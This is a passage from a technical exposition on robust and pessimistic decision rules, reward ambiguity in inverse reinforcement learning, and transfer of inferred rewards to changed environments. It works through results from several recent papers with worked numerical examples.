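Another approach is to assume that the hidden variable can multiply or divide the odds of receiving a treatment by at most a factor Λ, as Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) do in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. If Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the clinic, the overall odds of getting A are 1 to 1. In the second world, they are 4 to 1 for mild patients and 1 to 4 for severe ones, so Λ must be at least 4 to allow for that world.

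With Λ = 4 and unlimited logs, the agent can conclude only that the average for A lies between 0.375 and 0.75. Half the patients received A, and 60% of them recovered. Among the others, the share who would have recovered on A could be as low as 60%/4 = 15%, so the lowest possible average for A is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.375. Similar arithmetic gives the upper limit for A and a range of 0.3125 to 0.6875 for B.

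Jin, Xu and colleagues study two pessimistic objectives, which lead to opposite choices here if B is the baseline. An agent that maximises the lowest average outcome chooses A. An agent that maximises the lowest improvement over the baseline keeps B, because switching to A could lower the recovery rate by as much as 0.31. It would switch only if Λ were below 1.25. The agent that chooses A permanently loses 0.2 if the second world is real, and the agent that keeps B permanently loses 0.1 if there is no confounding.

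The paper proves that regret falls roughly as 1/√n for a fixed class of policies. Regret here means the shortfall in worst-case performance relative to the best worst-case performance available, so it can reach 0 while regret under the true dynamics stays the same.

The logs don't determine Λ either, since worlds with Λ = 1 and Λ = 4 fit them equally well. In a simulation with a true Λ of about 4.5, a method that ignored confounding treated 95% of people. The rule based on improvement over a baseline earned the most when the designers set Λ to about 2.7, well below its true value. Someone with only the logs couldn't find that setting.

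Outside evidence can help in choosing Λ. Jin, Xu and colleagues also analyse a study of 9,223 applicants for job training in which the organisers randomised eligibility, but about 23% of people didn't follow their assignment. The randomisation puts bounds on the effect of the training, and the researchers used these bounds to set Λ at 2.5 for one objective and 4.5 for the other. A standard method would have trained nearly everyone, while the cautious rules selected fewer people and favoured those with more education but lower previous earnings.

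Recording the hidden variable would solve the clinic's problem completely, because the agent could then see the first two rows of the table. Randomising the treatment would also work, because severity could then no longer influence who gets A. In the second world, the logged recovery rates would converge to 45% and 65%.

### Uncertainty sets of a fixed size

Sometimes an agent's decision rule keeps it uncertain about dynamics that the data could identify. This can happen in robust MDPs, where designers often fix the size of the uncertainty set in advance. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure 0.4 and the gamble from the first section, which wins with probability 0.6. If the designer's set always extends 0.25 either side of the observed frequency, the agent values the gamble at 0.35 even after a million plays, and loses 0.2 on average each time it declines. If the set were a confidence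 interval, which narrows with more data, the agent would have started gambling long before that.

Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity*, show how much the choice of worst-case rule matters when an agent could learn a fixed unknown. Their example is an investment problem rather than a robust MDP, and the agent chooses how much of an asset to hold in each period. Returns are normally distributed with a known variance σ² and a fixed but unknown mean x, called the drift, which lies in a known interval. The agent sees every return whether or not it invests, so it never has to explore. If it knew the drift, its best holding would be x/(λσ²), where λ measures its risk aversion.

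Under worst-case value, the agent always acts as if the drift were the value in the interval closest to 0. If the interval includes 0, the agent never invests, whatever returns it sees. With zero drift, any investment adds risk and earns nothing on average, so no policy has a better worst case than not investing. Learning would help only if the drift were nonzero, and those cases don't affect the worst case. The strict pessimist in the first section, which judged each rule before seeing any logs, refused to gamble for the same reason.

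An agent that minimises worst-case regret does the opposite. Its regret is measured against an agent that knows the drift, so staying out causes large regret whenever the drift is far from 0. The proof uses a simple policy that estimates the drift from the average return so far. For every drift in the interval, this policy's total regret over T periods grows only as fast as log T, so the minimax-regret policy's worst-case regret can grow no faster. A policy that held noticeably the wrong amount in a fixed fraction of periods would have regret that grows in proportion to T, so the fraction of periods in which the minimax-regret agent is noticeably wrong must go to 0.

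Both agents have the same data and the same interval of possible drifts, but only the first loses out permanently. It can avoid this by changing its rule, or by keeping maximin value and recomputing the interval from the returns. Suppose the asset's volatility is 15% a year and the observed average matches the true drift. With a 95% confidence interval, the pessimist would start investing after about eight months if the drift were 36% a year, and after nearly nine years if it were 10%. Similarly, if the threshold b used by Liu and colleagues were fixed, a rare but useful pair could stay excluded for ever. In their small test problems they set b to 10 divided by the number of samples, which lets in any pair that appears at least 10 times.

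Shrinking the set is right only if the dynamics stay the same, and Mueller and colleagues focus mainly on cases where they change. In one test the drift is 36% a year for five years and then −16% for another five. The minimax-regret agent specialises in the first regime and fails to adapt to the second. An agent that relies on the average of all past returns would struggle here, because that average would still be about +10% at the end of the ten years.

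Their remedy is to train policies in simulators where the unknown parameter occasionally changes, so that uncertainty about it neither disappears nor stays at its worst-case extreme. They tested this on hedging, which means trading a stock to offset a payment that depends on its price. One policy trained with a fixed volatility, and the other with a 1% chance each day that the simulator would redraw it. The second policy's greatest advantage after a volatility change was a risk score of 14.9 against 16.4, where lower is better. In its least favourable case, it scored 5.9 against 5.4. On S&P 100 stocks from 2016 to 2025, the second policy had the lowest risk for six of ten types of payment, and the first was slightly ahead on the other four. A designer who expects the dynamics to change may therefore reasonably accept slightly worse hedging throughout calm periods in exchange for smaller losses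 when a change comes.

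## Demonstrations used in the environment where they were given

Even unlimited logs can leave the dynamics uncertain, as the clinic's records did, and the agent may then keep losing reward indefinitely. Demonstrations leave far more uncertainty about the reward function, but an agent that acts in the same environment as the expert need not lose any reward.

Researchers call the task of inferring a reward from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with first setting it out formally, in 2000. Ng and Russell already saw that the answer wouldn't be unique. Suppose the reward is the same number c for every action in every state. Every policy then earns c/(1 − γ) in total, so every policy is optimal, and the constant reward explains whatever the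 expert does. (If runs can end early, this is true only for c = 0, because any other constant would favour longer or shorter runs.)

### Which rewards produce the same demonstrations

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns the unlimited data it would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data can separate R₁ from R₂. The function therefore sorts all possible rewards into groups, and a learner can at best find the group that contains the true reward. A task is another function, g, which takes a reward and returns the answer the user needs, such as an optimal policy. The task tolerates the ambiguity if

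f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

which means that all the rewards in a group give the same answer. Any answer that the user could compute from the data alone passes this test automatically.

The size of the groups depends on how the expert chooses. Take an expert who is optimal and who uses every optimal action some of the time. By Theorem 3.2 of the paper, a reward R₂ is in the same group as the true reward R₁ exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

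E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Here S′ is the random next state, and Ψ(s) turns out to be the highest value achievable from s under R₂. The two rewards must therefore agree on which actions are optimal in every state, but they can disagree completely about how bad the other actions are.

An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where −A(s, a) is the value that choosing a would lose and β measures how reliably the expert avoids losses. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, so their frequencies show how much each action loses. By Theorem 3.3, R₂ is in the true reward's group exactly when some function Φ satisfies

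E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′) + γΦ(S′)] − Φ(s) for every s and a.

The only remaining ambiguity is potential shaping and changes to the reward that average out over the possible next states. The same holds for an expert who maximises the reward plus a bonus for acting randomly (the maximum causal entropy model).

Theorems 3.2 and 3.3 assume that the learner sees the expert's whole policy. Theorem 3.6 covers demonstrations, which are runs of that policy and may miss some states because an optimal expert never enters them. The inequality from Theorem 3.2 must still hold everywhere, but the set of actions that give equality has to match the expert's only in the states the expert visits. In other states, any non-empty set of actions could be optimal, and the reward can be almost anything that doesn't make leaving the expert's route worthwhile.

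These groups mostly exclude constant rewards. If the expert uses every optimal action, an action the expert never takes must be strictly worse, whereas a constant reward makes all actions equally good. An expert who always takes the same one of two equally good roads breaks that assumption, and the learner can't tell from the runs whether this happened. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) uses a weaker condition, under which a reward r is feasible if J_r(π_E) = max J_r(π), where π_E is the expert's policy, J_r(π) is the value of policy π under r, and the maximum is over all policies. Every constant reward satisfies this condition when all runs have the same length.

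The choice of definition matters when an algorithm picks one feasible reward and plans with it, as is common. Under the conditions of Theorem 3.2, the algorithm can use any reward in the group, because they all have the same optimal policies. Under the weaker definition, it might pick a constant reward and could then return any policy.

### Copying the expert

Let F be the feasible set in the weaker sense. For every r in F, the expert's policy has the highest value that any policy can achieve under r, because that is what puts r in F. So an agent that copies the expert has

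regret = max J_r(π) − J_r(π_E) = 0 for every r in F.

The true reward is in F, so the agent's loss from ambiguity is 0, even though the agent may not know which reward in F is the true one.

The agent needs to copy the expert only in the states the expert reaches. Lazzati and colleagues show that every policy that matches a deterministic expert in those states has the same value as the expert under every feasible reward. Such a policy never enters the other states, so its choices there don't matter.

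The proof assumes that the expert is optimal and that the agent starts where the expert did, with the same dynamics, information and available actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that a change in the dynamics alone can make the ambiguity harmful, as the next section explains. If the expert falls 0.1 short of optimal under the true reward, an agent that copies it perfectly will too, however many demonstrations it sees.

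### How maximin value fails

A cautious agent might be expected to copy the expert, since copying is completely safe. Under maximin value it has no reason to.

Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that runs never end. The constant reward −1 is feasible and gives every policy a value of −1/(1 − γ). No allowed reward gives a lower value, so this is the lowest value of every policy, and all policies tie under the rule.

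Suppose an environment has a single state and two actions, a and b, with γ = 0.9, and the expert always picks a. The feasible rewards are all the pairs in which the reward for a is at least as high as the reward for b.

| Policy | Lowest value over the set | Highest regret over the set | Average value under a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | −10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Each action half the time | −10 | 10 | 0 |
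| Always b | −10 | 20 | −3.3 |

Maximin value allows the agent to pick b forever, and more demonstrations would never break the tie. If a is worth 1 and b is worth −1, an agent that always picks b loses 20, the largest possible loss in this environment.

Assuming that the expert uses every optimal action doesn't help much. It rules out the constant reward −1, but a reward of −0.999 for a and −1 for b stays in the set, as do rewards that are even closer together. Every policy's value can then fall arbitrarily close to −10, so the policies still tie under the rule.

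Maximin compares values across different rewards, but demonstrations provide no information about the overall level of the reward. Potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged but shifts every policy's value by the same amount, and that shift can change which reward is the worst case. In the first section's example of the goal X, the agent knew that getting nothing was worth 0, so it had a fixed reference point and could at least use maximin to make a choice.

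Minimax regret avoids the problem because it compares policies only under the same reward. The expert has zero regret under every feasible reward, so copying the expert is always among the best choices. If the expert is deterministic, copying is essentially the only best choice because, as Lazzati and colleagues point out, a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others is always feasible. Under that reward, any policy that departs from the expert in a state that the policy reaches has positive regret.

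Another repair keeps maximin but measures each policy's value relative to the expert's:

maximise over π the minimum over r in F of J_r(π) − J_r(π_E).

The expert is optimal for every r in F, so this difference is the regret with its sign reversed, and the two repairs give the same answer.

Averaging over the feasible rewards also works here, whatever the prior, because the expert has the highest value under each of them and therefore the highest average value. The prior mattered in the X example only because the agent there had options the expert never had.

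### When the learner can beat the expert

Apprenticeship learning drops the assumption that the expert is optimal. In the version that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004, the reward is a sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, with weights w that the learner doesn't know. Let μ(π) be the list of expected discounted feature totals under policy π. The value of π is then w·μ(π).

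The learner looks for a policy whose feature totals are close to the expert's. If the distance between μ(π) and μ(π_E) is at most ε and the weight vector has length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ε.

So the learner does about as well as the expert under every allowed set of weights, including the true one. It doesn't need to identify the weights, and its policy may look quite different from the expert's.

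Umar Syed and Robert Schapire formulated this as a game in 2007. They assumed the learner knows which direction is good for each feature, so all weights are at least 0, and they scaled the weights to add up to 1. The learner chooses the policy that maximises its lowest advantage over the expert, w·(μ(π) − μ(π_E)), across all such weights. It can always guarantee an advantage of 0 by copying the expert, and it can sometimes guarantee more.

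Suppose a driver scores 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for safety. One alternative policy scores 0.9 and 0.4, and another scores 0.4 and 0.9. Either alternative could be worse than the driver, depending on how the reward weights speed and safety. But an agent that tosses a coin before each run to choose between them averages 0.65 on both features, so it beats the driver by 0.15 whatever the weights are.

The minimax theorem of game theory allows us to swap the order of the two choices, so the learner's guaranteed advantage equals the expert's lowest regret across all the allowed weights. The advantage is positive only if the expert is suboptimal under every one of them; otherwise, the best guarantee is to match the expert. In the driving example, the feasible set would be empty because no weights make the driver optimal.

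To improve safely on the expert, the learner needs to know whether each feature raises or lowers the reward. If it had to allow for −w whenever it allowed for w, any difference from the expert that was a gain under one would be a loss under the other, so the safest policy would match the expert's feature totals exactly.

A learner can also beat an expert whose mistakes follow a known pattern. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 chooses between actions worth 1 and 0. The expert picks the better one 73% of the time, so a learner that copies the expert loses 0.27 per choice on average. A learner that knows the expert is Boltzmann-rational can infer that the more frequent action is better, take it every time and lose nothing. This works in larger problems too, because the ambiguity that remains under Theorem 3.3 never changes which policies are optimal.

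But the learner has to be right about the pattern of the demonstrator's mistakes. If a demonstrator takes the worse of two actions 60% of the time out of habit, a policy that copies the demonstrator loses 0.6 per choice on average. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the more frequent action is better. It then takes the worse action every time and loses 1 per choice, and more demonstrations only make it more confident.

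Skalse and Abate argue that nobody will ever fully remove this kind of error. Most algorithms assume some form of noisy optimality, with exponential discounting and no aversion to risk, whereas people often discount hyperbolically and are sensitive to risk. One response is to learn both the reward and the pattern of mistakes from the same behaviour, but Skalse and Abate report a theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that, if the learner favours simple explanations, some badly wrong ones will always remain available. The resulting loss can be permanent, and pessimism over the feasible set can't prevent it, because the true reward may not be in the set.

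### How many demonstrations copying needs

So far the agent has known the expert's policy. With only n demonstrations, it must estimate the policy from them, and some regret remains until n is large enough.

For a deterministic expert, the agent needs to see each state only once at each step of the run. Suppose the expert's runs can include K different combinations of state and step. If one of them occurs in a run with probability p, the chance that n demonstrations all miss it and a new run includes it is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most 1/(en), where e is about 2.72. The agent behaves exactly like the expert until it meets a combination it has never seen, so the chance of this happening in a new run is at most K/(en).

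With 10-step runs and rewards between −1 and 1, the agent can lose at most 20 in a run. With K = 50, the chance of meeting an unseen combination after 1,000 demonstrations is at most 1.8%, so the expected regret is at most 0.37. After 10,000 demonstrations, the expected regret is at most 0.037. This 1/n rate also holds for pessimistic planning from logs that come almost entirely from an expert.

Regret can even reach 0 with finite data. If the rarest of the 50 combinations occurs in 1% of runs, 690 demonstrations will include all 50 with probability at least 95%, and the agent can then copy the expert perfectly. Similarly, in Lazzati and colleagues' analysis, the required number of expert runs depends on how rare the expert's rarest behavior is, not on the accuracy the user wants.

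An expert who acts randomly is harder to copy, because the agent has to estimate probabilities. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a method that first fits a reward and then derives a policy from it. The method adds an entropy bonus for acting randomly and looks for the reward under which the expert's runs fall least short of the best achievable total. The bonus gives every reward exactly one optimal policy, so a constant reward now explains only an expert who chooses uniformly at random.

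For rewards that are linear in known features, the paper proves that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's runs and the learner's falls as 1/n, compared with 1/√n in earlier results for this kind of method. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The squared error in the estimated weights also falls as 1/n, and for deterministic dynamics no method can do much better. The error measure largely discounts directions in which changing the reward barely affects the fit, so the guarantee doesn't require the learner to resolve ambiguity that the demonstrations can't settle.

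By Pinsker's inequality, the learner's regret (its shortfall from the expert) is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so a 1/n rate for the divergence guarantees only a 1/√n rate for the regret. If no reward in the linear class reproduces the expert's behaviour, the divergence falls to the lowest level the class allows, which is above 0.

### Estimating the feasible set from logs

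Many researchers try to estimate the whole feasible set rather than a single policy or reward. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) traces the idea back to Ng and Russell's paper. Estimating the set is much harder than copying the expert, because to check whether a reward makes the expert optimal, the learner must know where the actions the expert rejected would have led.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the logs leave out some states and actions, even unlimited data can't determine the feasible set, meaning the rewards that make the expert optimal under the true dynamics. They instead estimate an inner set of rewards that make the expert optimal under every version of the dynamics that fits the logs, and an outer set of rewards that do so under at least one. The true feasible set always lies between these two sets, and no method can learn tighter limits from the same data.

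Their first algorithm, IRLO, estimates both sets to accuracy ε from roughly H³·Z·S/ε² logged runs, ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps, Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the logs can contain, and S is the largest number of states they can contain at any one step. With finite data, IRLO's inner set may include rewards that aren't feasible. A second algorithm, PIRLO, uses pessimism to prevent this. It keeps a confidence set of transition probabilities, then shrinks the inner set and widens the outer one to allow for all the probabilities in that set. With high probability, every reward in its inner set then makes the expert exactly optimal. Pessimism adds a term of order H⁶·S/(ρε²) to the number of runs needed, where ρ is the lowest probability with which the logs include any of the expert's moves.

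If the only data are the expert's runs, the inner set is very restrictive, because every reward in it must give the expert's action at least as much reward as any other action in the same state. The set can't represent an expert who gives up some reward now for a larger one later, since the learner doesn't know that the action with the larger immediate reward would have led somewhere worse. Logs of other actions can fix this.

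Reward ambiguity doesn't affect an agent that only has to copy the expert in the same environment. Copying gives zero regret under every feasible reward, so the agent doesn't have to identify those rewards. The ambiguity matters when someone wants the reward for another purpose, such as explaining what the expert was trying to do.

### Offline learners with the wrong reward

In the copying argument, the reward plays no part in choosing the policy. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar in offline algorithms that are supposed to maximise reward. Li, Misra and colleagues took standard sets of logs from simulated robots and either replaced the true rewards with zeros or random numbers between 0 and 1, or reversed their signs. They then trained about 16,000 agents in total on the altered logs, using five offline algorithms.

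The table gives results for ATAC, an algorithm that plans pessimistically. The hopper is a one-legged robot that must move forward without falling, and the half-cheetah is a two-legged runner. The scores use the true reward, and about 100 is expert level. The "Copying" agent imitates the logged actions and ignores rewards.

| Logs | Copying | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
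| Hopper, medium skill | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, varied policies | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium-skill hopper logs, all three wrong rewards led to higher scores than the true one. In the altered logs, the researchers had removed the moments when the hopper falls, which explains part of the gap. When they removed the same moments but kept the true reward, ATAC scored 88.1.

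Li and colleagues attribute the result to pessimism about the dynamics, which keeps an agent close to the logged states and actions whatever its reward. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the given reward without ever leaving the logged states and actions.

This produces good behaviour only if the logs cover an optimal policy and have what the paper calls a positive data bias. That bias means that any policy that is nearly optimal in the constrained problem under the wrong reward is also nearly optimal under the true reward. Logs from an optimal expert meet this condition perfectly, since following the expert is the only way to stay within them. This is the same copying argument as before, and it explains the third row of the table.

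The medium-skill hopper logs meet the condition for a different reason. A run ends when the hopper falls, so the long runs are also the good ones. An agent trained to stay in states the logs cover for as long as possible has to keep the hopper upright. With the wrong rewards, ATAC did so for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed, while the policies that produced the logs lasted 457 steps on average. Staying in covered states can therefore make the agent much better than the behaviour it learned from, which simple copying can't do.

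The half-cheetah's runs all last 1,000 steps. Logs that mix medium and expert runs cover both kinds of behaviour, and only the true reward distinguishes them. With the wrong rewards, ATAC did worse on these logs than copying did. It also needed the true reward on the varied hopper logs, which contain many ways to stay upright.

Some algorithms were much less robust. On medium-skill logs from a two-legged walker, Conservative Q-Learning scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones. The favourable results also benefited from tuning that would be impossible without the true reward. For most of the algorithms, the researchers used true scores to choose the degree of pessimism separately for each set of logs and each type of reward.

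Pessimism about the dynamics can therefore make an error in the reward harmless if the logs mostly show good behaviour. But Li and colleagues warn that if the logs contain social biases, a pessimistic agent may reproduce them, and relabelling the data with a better reward won't easily correct this.

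## Demonstrations used in a changed environment

An agent that copies an optimal expert does as well as the expert if it faces the same problem, but often it will face a different one. A car may learn from drivers on a test track and then have to drive in a city, where copying their exact actions won't work. It then has to infer what the drivers were trying to achieve and make a new plan. Reward functions that favor the same driving on the track can favor different driving in the city, and more demonstrations on the track won't show which one is right.

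### When the same action leads somewhere else

Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or pull a lever. In the training environment, the lever leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The rewards in the two states might be (1, 1) or (2, 0). The lever's expected reward is 1 in both cases, so an optimal expert always pulls it. A Boltzmann-rational expert's mistakes usually reveal more about the reward function, but with β = 1 this expert pulls the lever 62% of the time in both cases. The demonstrations also record which state the lever led to, but the expert chose before finding out, so those records don't help distinguish the two reward functions.

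Now suppose the lever always leads to state 2, which is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. The right choice then depends on which reward is true, and the wrong choice earns 0.5 less than the right one.

Skalse and colleagues show in their Theorem 4.2 how far this can go. Take any true reward R₁, any old and new dynamics, and any function L that assigns a number to each state and action. There is always another reward R₂ that

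- has the same average as R₁ over the next states under the old dynamics, for every state and action, and
- has the average L(s, a) under the new dynamics, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

The proof needs only two linear equations for each changed pair. For the lever, whose payoffs in the two states are x and y, the equations are 0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and y = L. These give x = 2 − L for any L, so the lever's new value can be any number. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

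Every type of expert in the previous section gives the same demonstrations under R₁ and R₂, so wherever the dynamics have changed, the demonstrations put no bound on the immediate reward the agent should expect.

The theorem allows rewards of any size, though, which matters when the change is small. If the chance of reaching state 2 rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, the payoffs would have to be 6 and −4 to make the lever worthless. If payoffs are known to lie between 0 and 2, the lever is still worth at least 0.8. Under those limits, the best choice can change only if the chance of state 2 rises above 0.75.

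When the lever always leads to state 2, the same limits allow pulling it to be worth anything from 0 to 2. The maximin agent always takes the sure 0.5, which is 0.5 less than it would get from the lever if the payoffs are (1, 1). A minimax-regret agent pulls the lever 75% of the time, which keeps its worst-case regret to 0.375. This regret comes from the ambiguity, and it was 0 in the old environment with the same demonstrations.

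### Rewards that ignore the next state

Theorem 4.2 needs rewards that depend on the next state. Many models let the reward depend only on the current state and action, and then nobody can shift reward from one outcome of an action to another. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational, the only ambiguity left is potential shaping, averaged over the next states of the old dynamics. This leaves one free number, Φ(s), for each state. Under new dynamics, a shaped reward misprices each action by

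γ(E_old[Φ(S′)] − E_new[Φ(S′)]),

where E_old and E_new are the averages under the old and new dynamics.

The lever example still works here if the agent collects its payoff while it is in state 1 or state 2 and we ignore discounting. Changing the payoffs from (1, 1) to (2, 0) is the same as setting Φ to −1 in state 1 and +1 in state 2. These values of Φ average to 0 when both states are equally likely. When the lever always leads to state 2, the formula gives an error of −1, which is the gap between a lever worth 1 and a lever worth 0.

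The restriction does help in other ways. If rewards depend only on the state, and the expert could also have walked straight to state 2, we could infer what that state is worth from a Boltzmann-rational expert's choices. With next-state rewards, reaching state 2 by lever could be worth a different amount from reaching it on foot, so the expert's walks would give us no information about the reward for using the lever.

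The restriction may not be justified. A modeller can always rewrite a reward that depends on the next state as one that doesn't by adding extra states, but Skalse and colleagues point out that the data may not record those states. In that case, using the simpler form means assuming that the true reward doesn't depend on the next state.

### Changes that do no harm

Economists have studied almost the same problem for decades. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person or firm repeatedly picks from a few options, such as replacing a bus engine or keeping it running. Researchers infer the payoffs from the choices, then predict what would happen under a different policy. The models add noise to each choice, so the decision-maker resembles an expert who sometimes acts at random.

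Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, credit John Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) with showing that such data don't identify the payoffs, because there are more unknown payoffs than independent numbers in the data. With 2 actions and 100 states, there are 200 unknown payoffs, but the data supply only 100 independent numbers because the probabilities of the two actions in each state add up to 1. That leaves 100 payoffs free, one per state, just as Φ does.

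However, researchers usually want a prediction rather than the payoffs themselves, and the data can identify the first without the second. Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out when this happens for almost any change a policymaker might make:

| Change | Do the data identify the new behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to some payoffs | Yes |
| Multiplying all payoffs by the same number | Yes |
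| Removing an action, with the same states and transitions | Yes |
| Adding an action | Only if its payoffs and transitions combine existing ones in a particular way |
| Changing some payoffs by a percentage | Generally no |
| Changing the transition probabilities | Generally no |

Suppose the data show that entering a market is worth 2 to a firm. Revenue might be 10 and the entry cost 8, or revenue might be 5 and the cost 3. A subsidy of 2 raises the value of entry to 4 in both cases. A subsidy that covers half the cost raises it to 6 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, so the researcher can't predict how many firms will enter.

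Kalouptsidi and colleagues give an exact test for whether the data identify the new behaviour when the transitions change. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, let J be any action chosen as a reference, and let I be the identity matrix. The data identify the new behaviour only if, for every action a other than J, (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹ is the same before and after the change. Someone who knows both sets of dynamics can check this without knowing the reward.

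Failing the test has practical consequences. An earlier model of US farmers' planting decisions had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero because the data couldn't identify them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on land prices, checked whether those costs were zero, and rejected that assumption. Both the original and corrected models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But for a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax, they predicted responses in opposite directions.

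The reassuring rows of the table depend on noise in the expert's choices. If an expert always takes the best action and someone then removes that action, the agent has to choose among options the expert never ranked. The reward ambiguity can then lead it to choose badly, even though the dynamics haven't changed.

The exact form of the noise matters too. Researchers usually choose it for computational convenience and often can't test it, as Christensen and Connault (2019) observe in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*. They show how to compute the smallest and largest predictions as the noise distribution varies around the assumed one.

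### Fixing the reward by assumption

The usual way to get a single answer is to add a normalisation, meaning an extra assumption that picks one reward from all those that fit. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a general version. They choose an anchor policy μ and a function g, and require that

Σ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s) in every state s,

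where the sum runs over the actions. In the simplest case, μ always takes the same action and g is 0, so that action earns nothing in any state. This adds exactly one restriction per state, which is how many were missing. They prove that the equations for the reward then have a unique solution, and so do the equations for the best policy in the new environment. The estimation problem is now well posed, and more data bring the estimates closer to a definite target.

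However, this assumption determines which reward the estimate converges to. In the lever example, anchoring the two states at 1 and 1 makes the agent pull the lever after the change, while anchoring them at 2 and 0 makes it take the sure 0.5. Both anchors fit every demonstration. Under either one, the uncertainty set shrinks to a single reward as data arrive, so maximin value and minimax regret give the same policy. If the anchor is wrong, the agent can lose 0.5 on every pull or refusal indefinitely, and its confidence intervals will not reveal the error.

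Hao, van der Laan and colleagues write that their paper "is not about resolving all reward ambiguities". They ask how estimation error carries over from the old environment to the new one after someone has chosen a normalisation. Their baseline method estimates the reward first and then plans with it, so any remaining error in the reward estimate directly affects the plan. Their alternative solves the equations for both steps together, which removes most of the effect of that error.

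They tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using "no treatment" as the anchor. The dynamics, the discount factor and the amount of randomness in the best policy all differed between the two environments. With 2,500 expert episodes from the old environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one, solving the equations together cut the mean squared error in the estimated state values from the baseline's 83.4 to 6.7. Regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so the baseline's policy was almost as good even though the estimate of its value was badly wrong.

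This experiment computes regret as if the anchored reward were the true one. The result therefore shows how well the methods perform when the anchor is right, but not how much a wrong anchor would hurt performance.

Suppose a researcher using the entry-and-exit models of Kalouptsidi and colleagues wrongly assumes that a firm gets nothing for its equipment when it leaves a market. Entry then looks less attractive than it really is, so the estimated entry costs have to be too low, or even negative, to explain why firms enter. The model's prediction of how firms would respond to a percentage subsidy on those costs can then go in the wrong direction.

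Better-grounded assumptions can sometimes replace an arbitrary anchor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) uses restrictions that economic theory already implies, such as payoffs that rise with market profitability. Choices alone identify neither the discount factor nor the payoffs, but these restrictions can narrow down the discount factor and sometimes the payoffs too. For one group of Iowa farmers, the profitability restriction put the yearly discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848, whereas most studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99.

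### Features that training never contained

A new environment may also contain things the old one didn't. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, one for each type of terrain, and the training environment had no lava. The lava feature then totals 0 for every policy in that environment, so its weight doesn't affect any comparison between the expert and the alternatives. The demonstrations are therefore compatible with any value of that weight.

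*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem when the evidence is a reward function written by a designer. In its example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps with dirt and grass, but forgets that lava might exist. A robot that optimizes her reward as written may drive through lava.

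They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, w* the weights she really wants, and φ̃ the average feature totals the robot would collect in training if it followed w̃. The model is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

The designer is therefore more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in training, as defined by w*, and β measures her skill. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, points out that the true rewards may lie outside the set the designer chooses from. For example, she may want the robot to avoid lava but have no reward in the set that expresses this.

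The robot starts with a prior over w* and updates it using Bayes' rule. To do this exactly, it would have to compute what it would have done under every reward the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. In the first, they use only a random sample of those rewards. In the second, they treat w̃ as if it were β expert demonstrations with feature totals φ̃ and apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

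The second approximation shows why this evidence has the same limits as demonstrations. It treats a more skilled designer as providing more demonstrations, but all of them come from maps without lava. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, the robot's beliefs about it never change.

### Planning around the unknown

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weights from the robot's updated beliefs and pick the path with the highest worst-case reward over the sample. They note that maximising expected reward would be the same as planning with the average weights, which discards the information about uncertainty.

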